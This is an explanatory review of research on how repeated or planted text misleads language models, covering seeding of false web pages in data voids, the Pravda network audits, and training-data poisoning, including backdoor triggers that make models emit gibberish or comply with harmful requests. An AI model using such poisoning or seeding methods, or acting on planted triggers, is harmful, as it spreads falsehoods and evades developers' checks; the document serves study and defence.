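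People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four small models for this effect by including the same statement in five successive simulated news feeds, then having the models rate its truth from 1 to 7. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements 0.98 points higher than new ones, Llama 3.1 8B rated them 0.10 points higher, and GPT-5 nano showed no significant difference. Qwen2.5 7B rated them 1.01 points higher for truth but also 1.18 points higher for importance, so it may have responded to familiarity in general. All but GPT-5 nano were also among Schuster's models and followed the repeated table there, including Llama, whose truth ratings had barely changed with repetition.

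### When the majority deserves to win

Following the majority is often sensible. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and each source is right with a known probability p, independently of the others. Each source that supports an answer then multiplies that answer's odds by p/(1 − p), and each source that opposes it divides them by the same factor.

As a hypothetical example, if a social media user is right 70% of the time and a government agency 90%, the user's support for a claim multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the agency's opposition divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

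| Support against the agency | Odds | Probability that the users are right |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 2.33 ÷ 9 | 21% |
| Two users, one copying the other | 2.33 ÷ 9 | 21% |
| Two independent users | 2.33² ÷ 9 | 38% |
| Three independent users | 2.33³ ÷ 9 | 59% |

A second, independent user justifies a shift in confidence but not yet a change of answer, while a copy doesn't justify even the shift. If users were also right 90% of the time, the odds favoring two independent users over the agency would be 9² ÷ 9, or 9 to 1. The users would then have a 90% probability of being right, and the majority's answer should be preferred.

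Schuster's models weren't given information about how reliable the sources were, so favoring two users over an agency isn't clearly a mistake. Their inconsistency is a clearer fault. The shift was five times as large when two users each had a table as when both were named on one table, though the testimony is much the same. A table that the same user supplies twice should also count only once.

Documents are not independent just because none of them copied another. Ten journalists may each predict, without reading one another, that the favourite will win a final. None of them saw the result, so a single report from someone who did should outweigh all ten forecasts. Metales and colleagues point out that independent reports can also repeat the same error.

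### Getting models to discount copies

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Schuster's team told models to assess the credibility of sources and not to be influenced by repetition alone. This weakened the bias in most cases, but only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

Finetuning worked better in Gemma 3 4B, the one model it was tried on. A copy of the model was trained to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The sources were newspapers and named individuals in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, finetuning reduced the effect of repetition by 78.3% when an agency contradicted a social media user, from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When an agency contradicted a table with no source, the effect fell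 by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the model's original preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

In all these tests, the models had to pick an answer from neat tables immediately, without reasoning. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their set-up, but note that real documents are harder to sort.

Metales's team tried such sorting on real news articles into which they had inserted claims. They grouped articles that seemed to be copies and showed the model one report from each group. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore also counted a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier report.

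When phi4 was given all the reports, it accepted 67% of the false claims that came with ten rewritten copies. When it was given only one report per group, it accepted 14%, or 34% if the rewriter had added invented details to disguise the copying. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, that share fell by 10 points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

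The method has two large gaps. It detected only 17% of the pairs in which two outlets had each reworked the same source in the ordinary way, because journalists usually add new names and figures. It also did not account for outlets that agree on a false claim without copying each other's text, which a propaganda network could arrange.

Labelling copies instead of removing them has a different drawback. With a note that the reports shared one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim, but it also rejected every true one. Without the note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources.

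### Copied support in a working search assistant

All of these experiments used documents arranged by hand. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent, where most of the team work. They traced the cited pages to their "evidence roots", the origins of the information. In 85 answers, or 33.2%, the assistant cited several pages that lacked independent roots. In another 32, it ignored a contradiction among the sources.

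These figures show that an assistant can present one source as several, so a reader who counts citations may overestimate how well supported an answer is. They can't establish whether copies caused errors, because all 256 answers had already passed Tencent's check for correctness.

Zhao's team then trained a Qwen3-8B model, rewarding it for well-grounded answers but not for correctness. On 512 questions, the share of answers that cited at least two independent roots for their main claim rose from 31% to 62%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The retrieved documents stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the model used and cited them.

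Newer models do respond to how reliable a source seems. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, presented false claims to two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four adopted a claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source increased. One version of the prompt described several sources that agreed on the wrong answer as independent, whereas a search assistant has to work out from the pages whether its sources are independent.

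Neither study varied the number of copies. To test whether repetition causes errors in a search assistant, researchers could keep one correct report of a final among its search results, add copies of a page that names the wrong winner, and record when the answer changes.

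## False pages planted for search assistants to find

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a false page on the web and checked which search assistants repeated it. This was seeding, which means publishing content so that models will retrieve or learn from it and repeat its claims. One page was enough because he had picked a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that a few pages can dominate search results.

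### The hot-dog champion

Germain's page, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", put him first with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that doesn't exist. The other names belonged to invented reporters and to real ones who had given him permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a podcast interview, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how the answers changed after the BBC ran his story:

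| Assistant | Before publicity | After publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini app and AI Overviews) | Repeated the page almost word for word | AI Overviews: no prominent technology journalists are known for this |
| ChatGPT | Repeated the ranking | Gave a hypothetical ranking without Germain; when pressed, traced his title to one misleading or humorous source |
| Claude | Did not repeat it | Not reported |

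Claude may have judged the page unreliable, or it may simply not have found it yet. Gizmodo leaves both possibilities open.

The error doesn't fit the definition of a frequency-driven one, because the right answer wasn't available to read. People seldom have reason to write that a contest did not take place, so Germain's page was the only relevant one that a search on the topic could return.

ChatGPT's later, hypothetical ranking looks more like an effect of frequency. It put Kara Swisher first, followed by three other journalists who, according to Gizmodo, are among the biggest names in technology reporting. If ChatGPT already leaned towards famous names in February, Germain's page succeeded despite that tendency. But OpenAI may have changed the system in between.

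Two planted answers competed in only one episode of this case. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming that she had won a later contest in Paris, but an assistant still named Germain, who can't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT. He suspects that his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. Co-occurrence would explain this well, since a debunking also puts his name beside "hot dogs". The age of his page or the BBC's standing with search engines would explain it too, and one failed attempt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

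Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. The interview took place after the BBC story had publicized his other false page, yet when the presenter searched Google for hula-hooping traffic police, its AI Overview described two of the officers as real.

### An eye condition that nobody had

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an invented condition of sore eyes and pink eyelids that they linked to computer screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the project, drawing on a report in Nature.

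The papers contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." By April 2024, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

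Some of these answers came from questions that named the condition. The word was new, so a search for it could find little besides the team's own pages. Other questions described symptoms, which real conditions also fitted. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that assistants first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Her recollection isn't a count, but it suggests that assistants were less likely to offer the invented condition when real ones could also explain the symptoms.

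The chatbots' early answers about bixonimania seem more likely to have come from retrieval than from training, although she designed the project around training data and people often cite it as a case of corrupted training. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, but the chatbots were describing bixonimania within a few months of the first posts. She says she noticed the effect "immediately", and mentions that chatbots also take in information from the internet in real time.

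The case is clearer evidence of weak source checking. An assistant that read the whole preprint and believed it would have rejected the condition. Perhaps the assistants saw only a title or an extract, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it cited PayPal's website without opening it. Human readers were no more careful. A peer-reviewed journal published, and has since retracted, a paper that cited one of the preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more confident. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing chatbot answers from before and after the citation appeared.

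The preprint server has removed both papers, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article. Anyone who searches for the word today will find accounts of the hoax, so no one can repeat the original test.

### Three and a half million articles

The third case, the Pravda network, involves far more text. It is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month. The organisation concluded that the real audience was probably AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

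Leaked documents from a different Russian operation make that motive more credible. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions. The files include plans for sites that imitate Wikipedia and for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, whose stated purpose is to influence search engines and chatbots. These plans are evidence of intent, but they don't show that any chatbot gave a different answer.

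NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried to measure the effect of the Pravda network. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard's analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. They asked neutrally whether the claim was true (the "innocent" prompt), asked a question that assumed it was true (the "leading" prompt), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation (the "malign" prompt). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

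One leading question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's social media platform, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban, and one cited three articles from the network of planted pages. When asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots wrongly said yes.

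The headline figure measures how often chatbots repeated these claims, not how often the network caused them to. A false claim was repeated in 151 answers, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false story on the network's sites, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of those may still have drawn on the network, since two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, but others may have drawn on Russian state media or agreed with the question. Separate rates for the three kinds of prompt would have shown how much the question contributed, but NewsGuard didn't publish them. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product that supplies corrections to false claims.

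### Data voids or grooming

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They object that NewsGuard withheld its full list of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and grouped cases where chatbots repeated false claims with cases where they flagged the claims as disinformation. The last objection seems overstated, because under NewsGuard's scoring rules an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a refutation, although one that repeats the claim with a warning counts as a failure.

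On 22 April 2025 the academics put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to the Pravda network, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

What persuaded Alyukov's team that data voids were responsible was the kind of question that produced the links:

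| Kind of question | Answers | Answers with a link to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that the news media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched the network's stories | 160 | 20 |

The question "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" belongs to the first group, and a question about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia belongs to the third. The network's links appeared only where mainstream coverage was thin. The researchers argue that the links would have appeared in all three groups if the network had corrupted the chatbots generally.

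This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Copilot linked to the network 28 times and Grok six times, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. According to the study's *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025), each chatbot controlled whether it searched, so Gemini may have answered some questions from its training data alone. Alyukov's team concede that they can't rule out ordinary hallucination.

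Differences in prompts and timing also contributed to the gap between 34% and 5%. The academics asked for a yes or no answer to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas NewsGuard had asked why he banned it. The academics also used no prompts meant to defeat safeguards. By April, NewsGuard's own report had filled some of the voids it found by putting corrections of several of these claims on the web. UTS (2025) describes an informal check that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

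The two explanations are also more compatible than the debate suggests, because a data void is a state of the web and grooming is something a person tries to do with it. A false story can dominate a void because a network put it there. Alyukov's team acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that this one does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

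The network's 3.6 million articles may matter mainly because they cover so many topics, rather than because they repeat the same claims. A network that republishes nearly everything will have a page to match almost any obscure question, and Germain found that one matching page can be enough in a data void. In *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence argues instead that "saturation" with a narrative makes it almost inevitable that chatbots will repeat it. This is also possible, since copied documents swayed models in laboratory experiments. None of these audits compared claims the network published once with claims it published hundreds of times, which would be necessary to decide between the two explanations.

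Differences between languages offer some support for the scarcity explanation. Sadeghi reports that, in tests, chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where fewer reliable sources compete with it.

### Audits since the dispute

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims, counting both false answers and non-answers. This was down from 52% in the March audit, although the two audits may have tested different claims. But in an audit that August, according to Euronews (2025), six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, still stated as fact that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio.

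Maristany de las Casas (2025) ran a later audit, *Talking points*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), asking four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions slanted towards Russia and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material for a fixed opinion. The ISD counted citations but did not assess whether the answers were true.

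NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) compared chatbots with web search. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots fully refuted the narrative about three-quarters of the time. The first page of search results left it wholly unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often still. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

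The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% refuted them. The highest rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers.

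| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | False claim repeated | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | False claim supported | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| NPR, July 2026 (chatbots) | 180 | Narrative not fully refuted | About 25% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
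| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Contested or false claim repeated | 70–71% |

These rates don't form a trend, because each audit chose different topics and counted different things. GDI's figure is high partly because GDI tested only topics where it expected problems, and "contested" claims are not necessarily false. The figure still shows that data voids remained a serious weakness in late 2026, even for recent models. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) likewise found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January, though it did not limit the test to the Pravda network.

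### Where reliable pages compete

None of these cases shows planted pages overturning a well-documented fact, and the existing evidence suggests the opposite. Alyukov's three broad questions produced no links to the network. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news media had covered extensively, all except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia, despite the Kremlin's efforts to deny it. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position.

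NPR's test included a more recent event, Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, which Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed on Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Evidently, enough reliable reporting was available within weeks for them to answer correctly, even though the question assumed the false version.

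These few questions don't prove that seeding can't work on well-covered subjects. A planted page can change an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model relies on it over its own memory and the other pages. In Zhou's *RAG-Stress* experiment, false passages displaced some right answers, but the researchers put those passages directly into the input, so they did not have to outrank accurate pages in a search.

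It is also unknown whether planted pages work better when a model already leans towards the false answer. For example, a model might be more likely to repeat a false claim that a beaten favourite won than a false claim that a losing outsider did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools present more false information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. That concerns the balance of sources, not the model's prior leaning.

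Researchers could test whether false pages are more effective when they support an error the model already tends to make, without putting anything on the public web. They would first ask a model questions without search and note which wrong answers it favoured. They would then add equally convincing false pages to a closed collection of documents, some supporting those answers and others supporting wrong answers the model had not favoured. If the pages supporting favoured answers misled the model more often, that would link the effect of planted pages to associations learned in training.

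### Repairing answers and blocking sites

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The changes visible to outsiders mostly concern individual answers. Google's AI Overview stopped naming Germain, and Microsoft's Bing stopped generating AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had sent the company. Google said it had also updated some answers, but it disputed NPR's method, arguing that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them continuously.

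Blocking known sites covers more questions at once, but chatbots can still find the same story in other sources. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. Alyukov's team still found Copilot linking to the network's domains in late April, so any such change was incomplete. Sadeghi says that the network keeps registering new domains and that some chatbots that no longer cited it repeated its claims from other propaganda sites. The ISD recommends that companies either exclude state-attributed sources or label them clearly, and GDI proposes an exclusion list that is updated as new sites appear. Some developers also filter sites out before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network, from a model's training text.

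Sanctions have not kept such sources out of chatbots' answers. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still presenting material from sanctioned outlets that September. Gemini declined to answer some of the ISD's slanted questions, which avoids repeating propaganda but leaves the user without a correction.

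Neither a block list nor a refusal to discuss the war would have stopped the hot-dog page, which came from a real journalist's website. In such cases, a model has to recognise that its only evidence is one unsupported page. Alyukov's team suggest that search engines pass warnings about data voids on to the chatbots that use them. Some search engines already show people such warnings, though inconsistently. The team also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill voids before false pages do.

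When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. A second look helps most when a better source exists or when the assistant says that it has found none.

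## False text planted in training data

Planting false text in training data, which researchers call data poisoning, is slower and less certain than planting a page for search assistants, which can change an answer as soon as a search retrieves it. A developer's crawler (a program that collects web pages) has to pick up the text, the developer's filters have to let it through, and training on it has to change the model's weights enough to affect an answer. But deleting the page doesn't restore the weights, so the error can last until the developer trains the model again, whereas a page planted for search assistants loses its effect once searches stop finding it.

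### Reaching the training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that outsiders could alter the large web datasets used for training. The team examined ten popular datasets. Many dataset publishers don't distribute fixed copies of the content, so what a developer downloads can differ from what the curators saw. The team knew of no case of anyone exploiting this. They proposed integrity checks, which detect altered content, and a delay before copying an editable site, which gives moderators time to undo false edits.

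Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as reader comments, would end up in a training set. They worked with saved pages and posted nothing on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps them) × P(filters keep the page)

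The values were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, which multiply to about 0.0013, or one page in 750. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. The estimate depends on Dolma 3's filters, and it may be too high because some sites guard against automated comments in ways a saved page doesn't show.

### What 250 documents did

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that surprisingly few planted documents are enough to affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger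 phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

The trigger worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the effect was similar in both. The team found the same pattern when they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of planted examples needed.

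This result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model say that a beaten finalist won. None of the clean text in the main experiment, however much there was, contained a different continuation after the trigger. Accurate reports of a final give a different answer, and training on each of them makes that answer more probable. A planted fact also has to appear in replies to ordinary questions, whereas the gibberish appeared only after one particular phrase.

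Souly's team also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this response.

### False claims about medicine

Vaccine misinformation does compete with plenty of accurate text on the web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted false medical articles into the Pile, the public collection that Kang and Choi searched, and trained models on the altered text. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Popular benchmarks failed to distinguish the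 affected models from clean ones.

The 0.001% figure makes the attack look more powerful than it was, because it is a share of training text on all subjects. The false articles must have made up a far larger share of the text about vaccines. The outcome measure is also broad, so a rise in harmful content doesn't show that the model reversed any particular fact it would otherwise have known.

### Which false facts take hold

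In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relies on a planted claim or merely repeats it. They were studying planting false facts as a possible safety tool rather than as an attack. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time, using 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 facts fell into four groups. In a separate test on a smaller model, the team trained probes (simple classifiers that read hidden states) to tell the false facts from true ones:

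| Kind of false fact | Example | Could probes identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
| Earlier event, plausible | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

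Most of the false claims outside the last group were learned robustly. The models used them when writing code and making rough estimates, and kept asserting them through four rounds of argument with another model. More reasoning didn't help a Qwen3 model find the errors. The blatant falsehoods were less robust. The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

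The Dustin Johnson claim is the closest to a wrong sports result, since he did join LIV Golf and the original training text said so. Models generally began to favour false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, at least eight times as many as Souly's trigger needed. The probability the model assigned to the false version beforehand explained nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. A claim that a favourite won may therefore be easier to implant than the same claim about an outsider, if the model already gives the favourite a higher probability of having won.

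We can't infer from these document counts how many false pages a web crawl would need to contain. Slocum's documents all agreed with one another, and the model was trained on them after its main training had finished. In a crawl, false pages would be mixed with true ones, and the model would keep training on both.

### Changing an answer without changing a decision

Slocum's team also found that paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well when a task depended on the fact indirectly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a similar gap in eight models trained on repeated statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions.

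The researchers then had a simple program choose the capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. The models had learned to complete a sentence, but much of their information about France remained usable.

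Tian and Rizoiu tested the effect of real misinformation by training a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were asserted in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

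The model often made this claim without giving the false number. As in Brian Hood's case, it connected the right people with the right event but gave them the wrong role. Searching only for "183" would have missed many of these errors.

### Number or share

Souly and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. Their results support this for triggers, but for facts the more relevant figure is the share of documents answering the same question that are false. In their main experiment this share was always 100%, because only planted documents contained the trigger.

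Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 documents in a training set correctly report who won a final, and that 250 false ones are just enough to make the model name the loser. If the training set grows and the accurate reports grow with it, the two views give very different predictions:

| Size of training set | True reports | False reports needed if number matters | False reports needed if share matters | Share that 250 would represent |
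|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 20% |
| 10 times larger | 10,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| 100 times larger | 100,000 | 250 | 25,000 | 0.25% |

Wide coverage protects a famous result if the share of false documents matters, but if only their number matters, the result is no safer in a large training set than in a small one. The distinction makes no difference when nobody else writes about the subject, as with "bixonimania" before the hoax became known, because a larger training set then doesn't contain more true reports.

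Several experiments show that the balance between true and false text matters. The log-linear law of knowledge overshadowing, for instance, depends on a ratio. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 settled facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

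Those models had already learned many of the facts, whereas Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch, mostly on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule and were as common as the right ones, the models generally showed no preference for right solutions over wrong ones. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% were wrong, they preferred it in 90%. When the errors were random, one of the larger models modestly favored the right solutions. Models may therefore be more likely to learn a false story told consistently across many pages than scattered mistakes.

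Neither result settles the dispute. The total was fixed in Churina's experiment, so a higher share of false statements also meant a higher number of them. The same problem affects *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, in which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's general ability to predict clean text declines as a power of the corrupted share. They also measured overall quality, not whether the model learned a specific falsehood.

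Graf's team varied both the share and the size of the training set, which allows a better comparison. They planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how much more often the model then preferred that company. Each model received about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the amount of planted text follows from the share:

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase in preference |
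|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The first two rows have almost the same amount of planted text and similar effects, despite a tenfold difference in share, and so do the last two. This favours the view that the number of planted passages matters, even though the larger training set presumably contained more ordinary text about the companies. But larger models may also learn more from each passage, which would offset the dilution. The training text also contains no settled answer to which company is better, so the planted passages had no established fact to overturn.

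Clean text can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models finetuned on a mixture of clean and planted examples adopted a persona linked to the name Michael most often when the planted share was neither very low nor very high. Gemma 3 4B did so 77.3% of the time with 600 planted examples among 20,000 clean ones. When planted examples made up at least 60% of the mixture, the average rate was at most 4.9%. Only clean examples of the same kind as the planted ones had this effect. The planted behaviour was a persona rather than a factual claim, but the result is a reason not to assume that dilution always helps.

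Researchers could settle the matter for facts by keeping the false documents constant, adding increasing numbers of true ones and repeating the test at several model sizes. For now, the number of planted documents seems the better guide for triggers and for subjects that nobody else covers. For a well-reported final, the accurate reports should also be considered.

### Filtering, weighting and checking

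Developers routinely remove duplicate pages, which should limit the effect of simple copying. In Graf's simulation, however, deduplication did not change how much planted text survived, presumably because it compared whole documents and the pages around the comments differed. Comparing wording more strictly would still miss rewritten copies, as it did in Metales's test.

Giving some sources less weight is more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time. Developers can't leave this judgment to the model, because models learned false facts about equally well whether Slocum and colleagues revised the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. The drawback of source weighting is that an open forum may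 be the only source for a long-tail fact.

Filters that look for unusual text can catch gibberish, but a fluent false report looks normal. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes such filters as largely ineffective against planted examples that resemble ordinary data. A filter that removed claims contradicting the majority would catch some of these examples, but it might also delete the first accurate reports of an upset because they contradict all the previews that confidently predicted a different result.

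Later training can reduce the effect of planted text. After Graf's team finetuned their models to follow instructions, the largest share of planted text raised the preferred company's score by 2.6 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 19 before finetuning. In the smallest model, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

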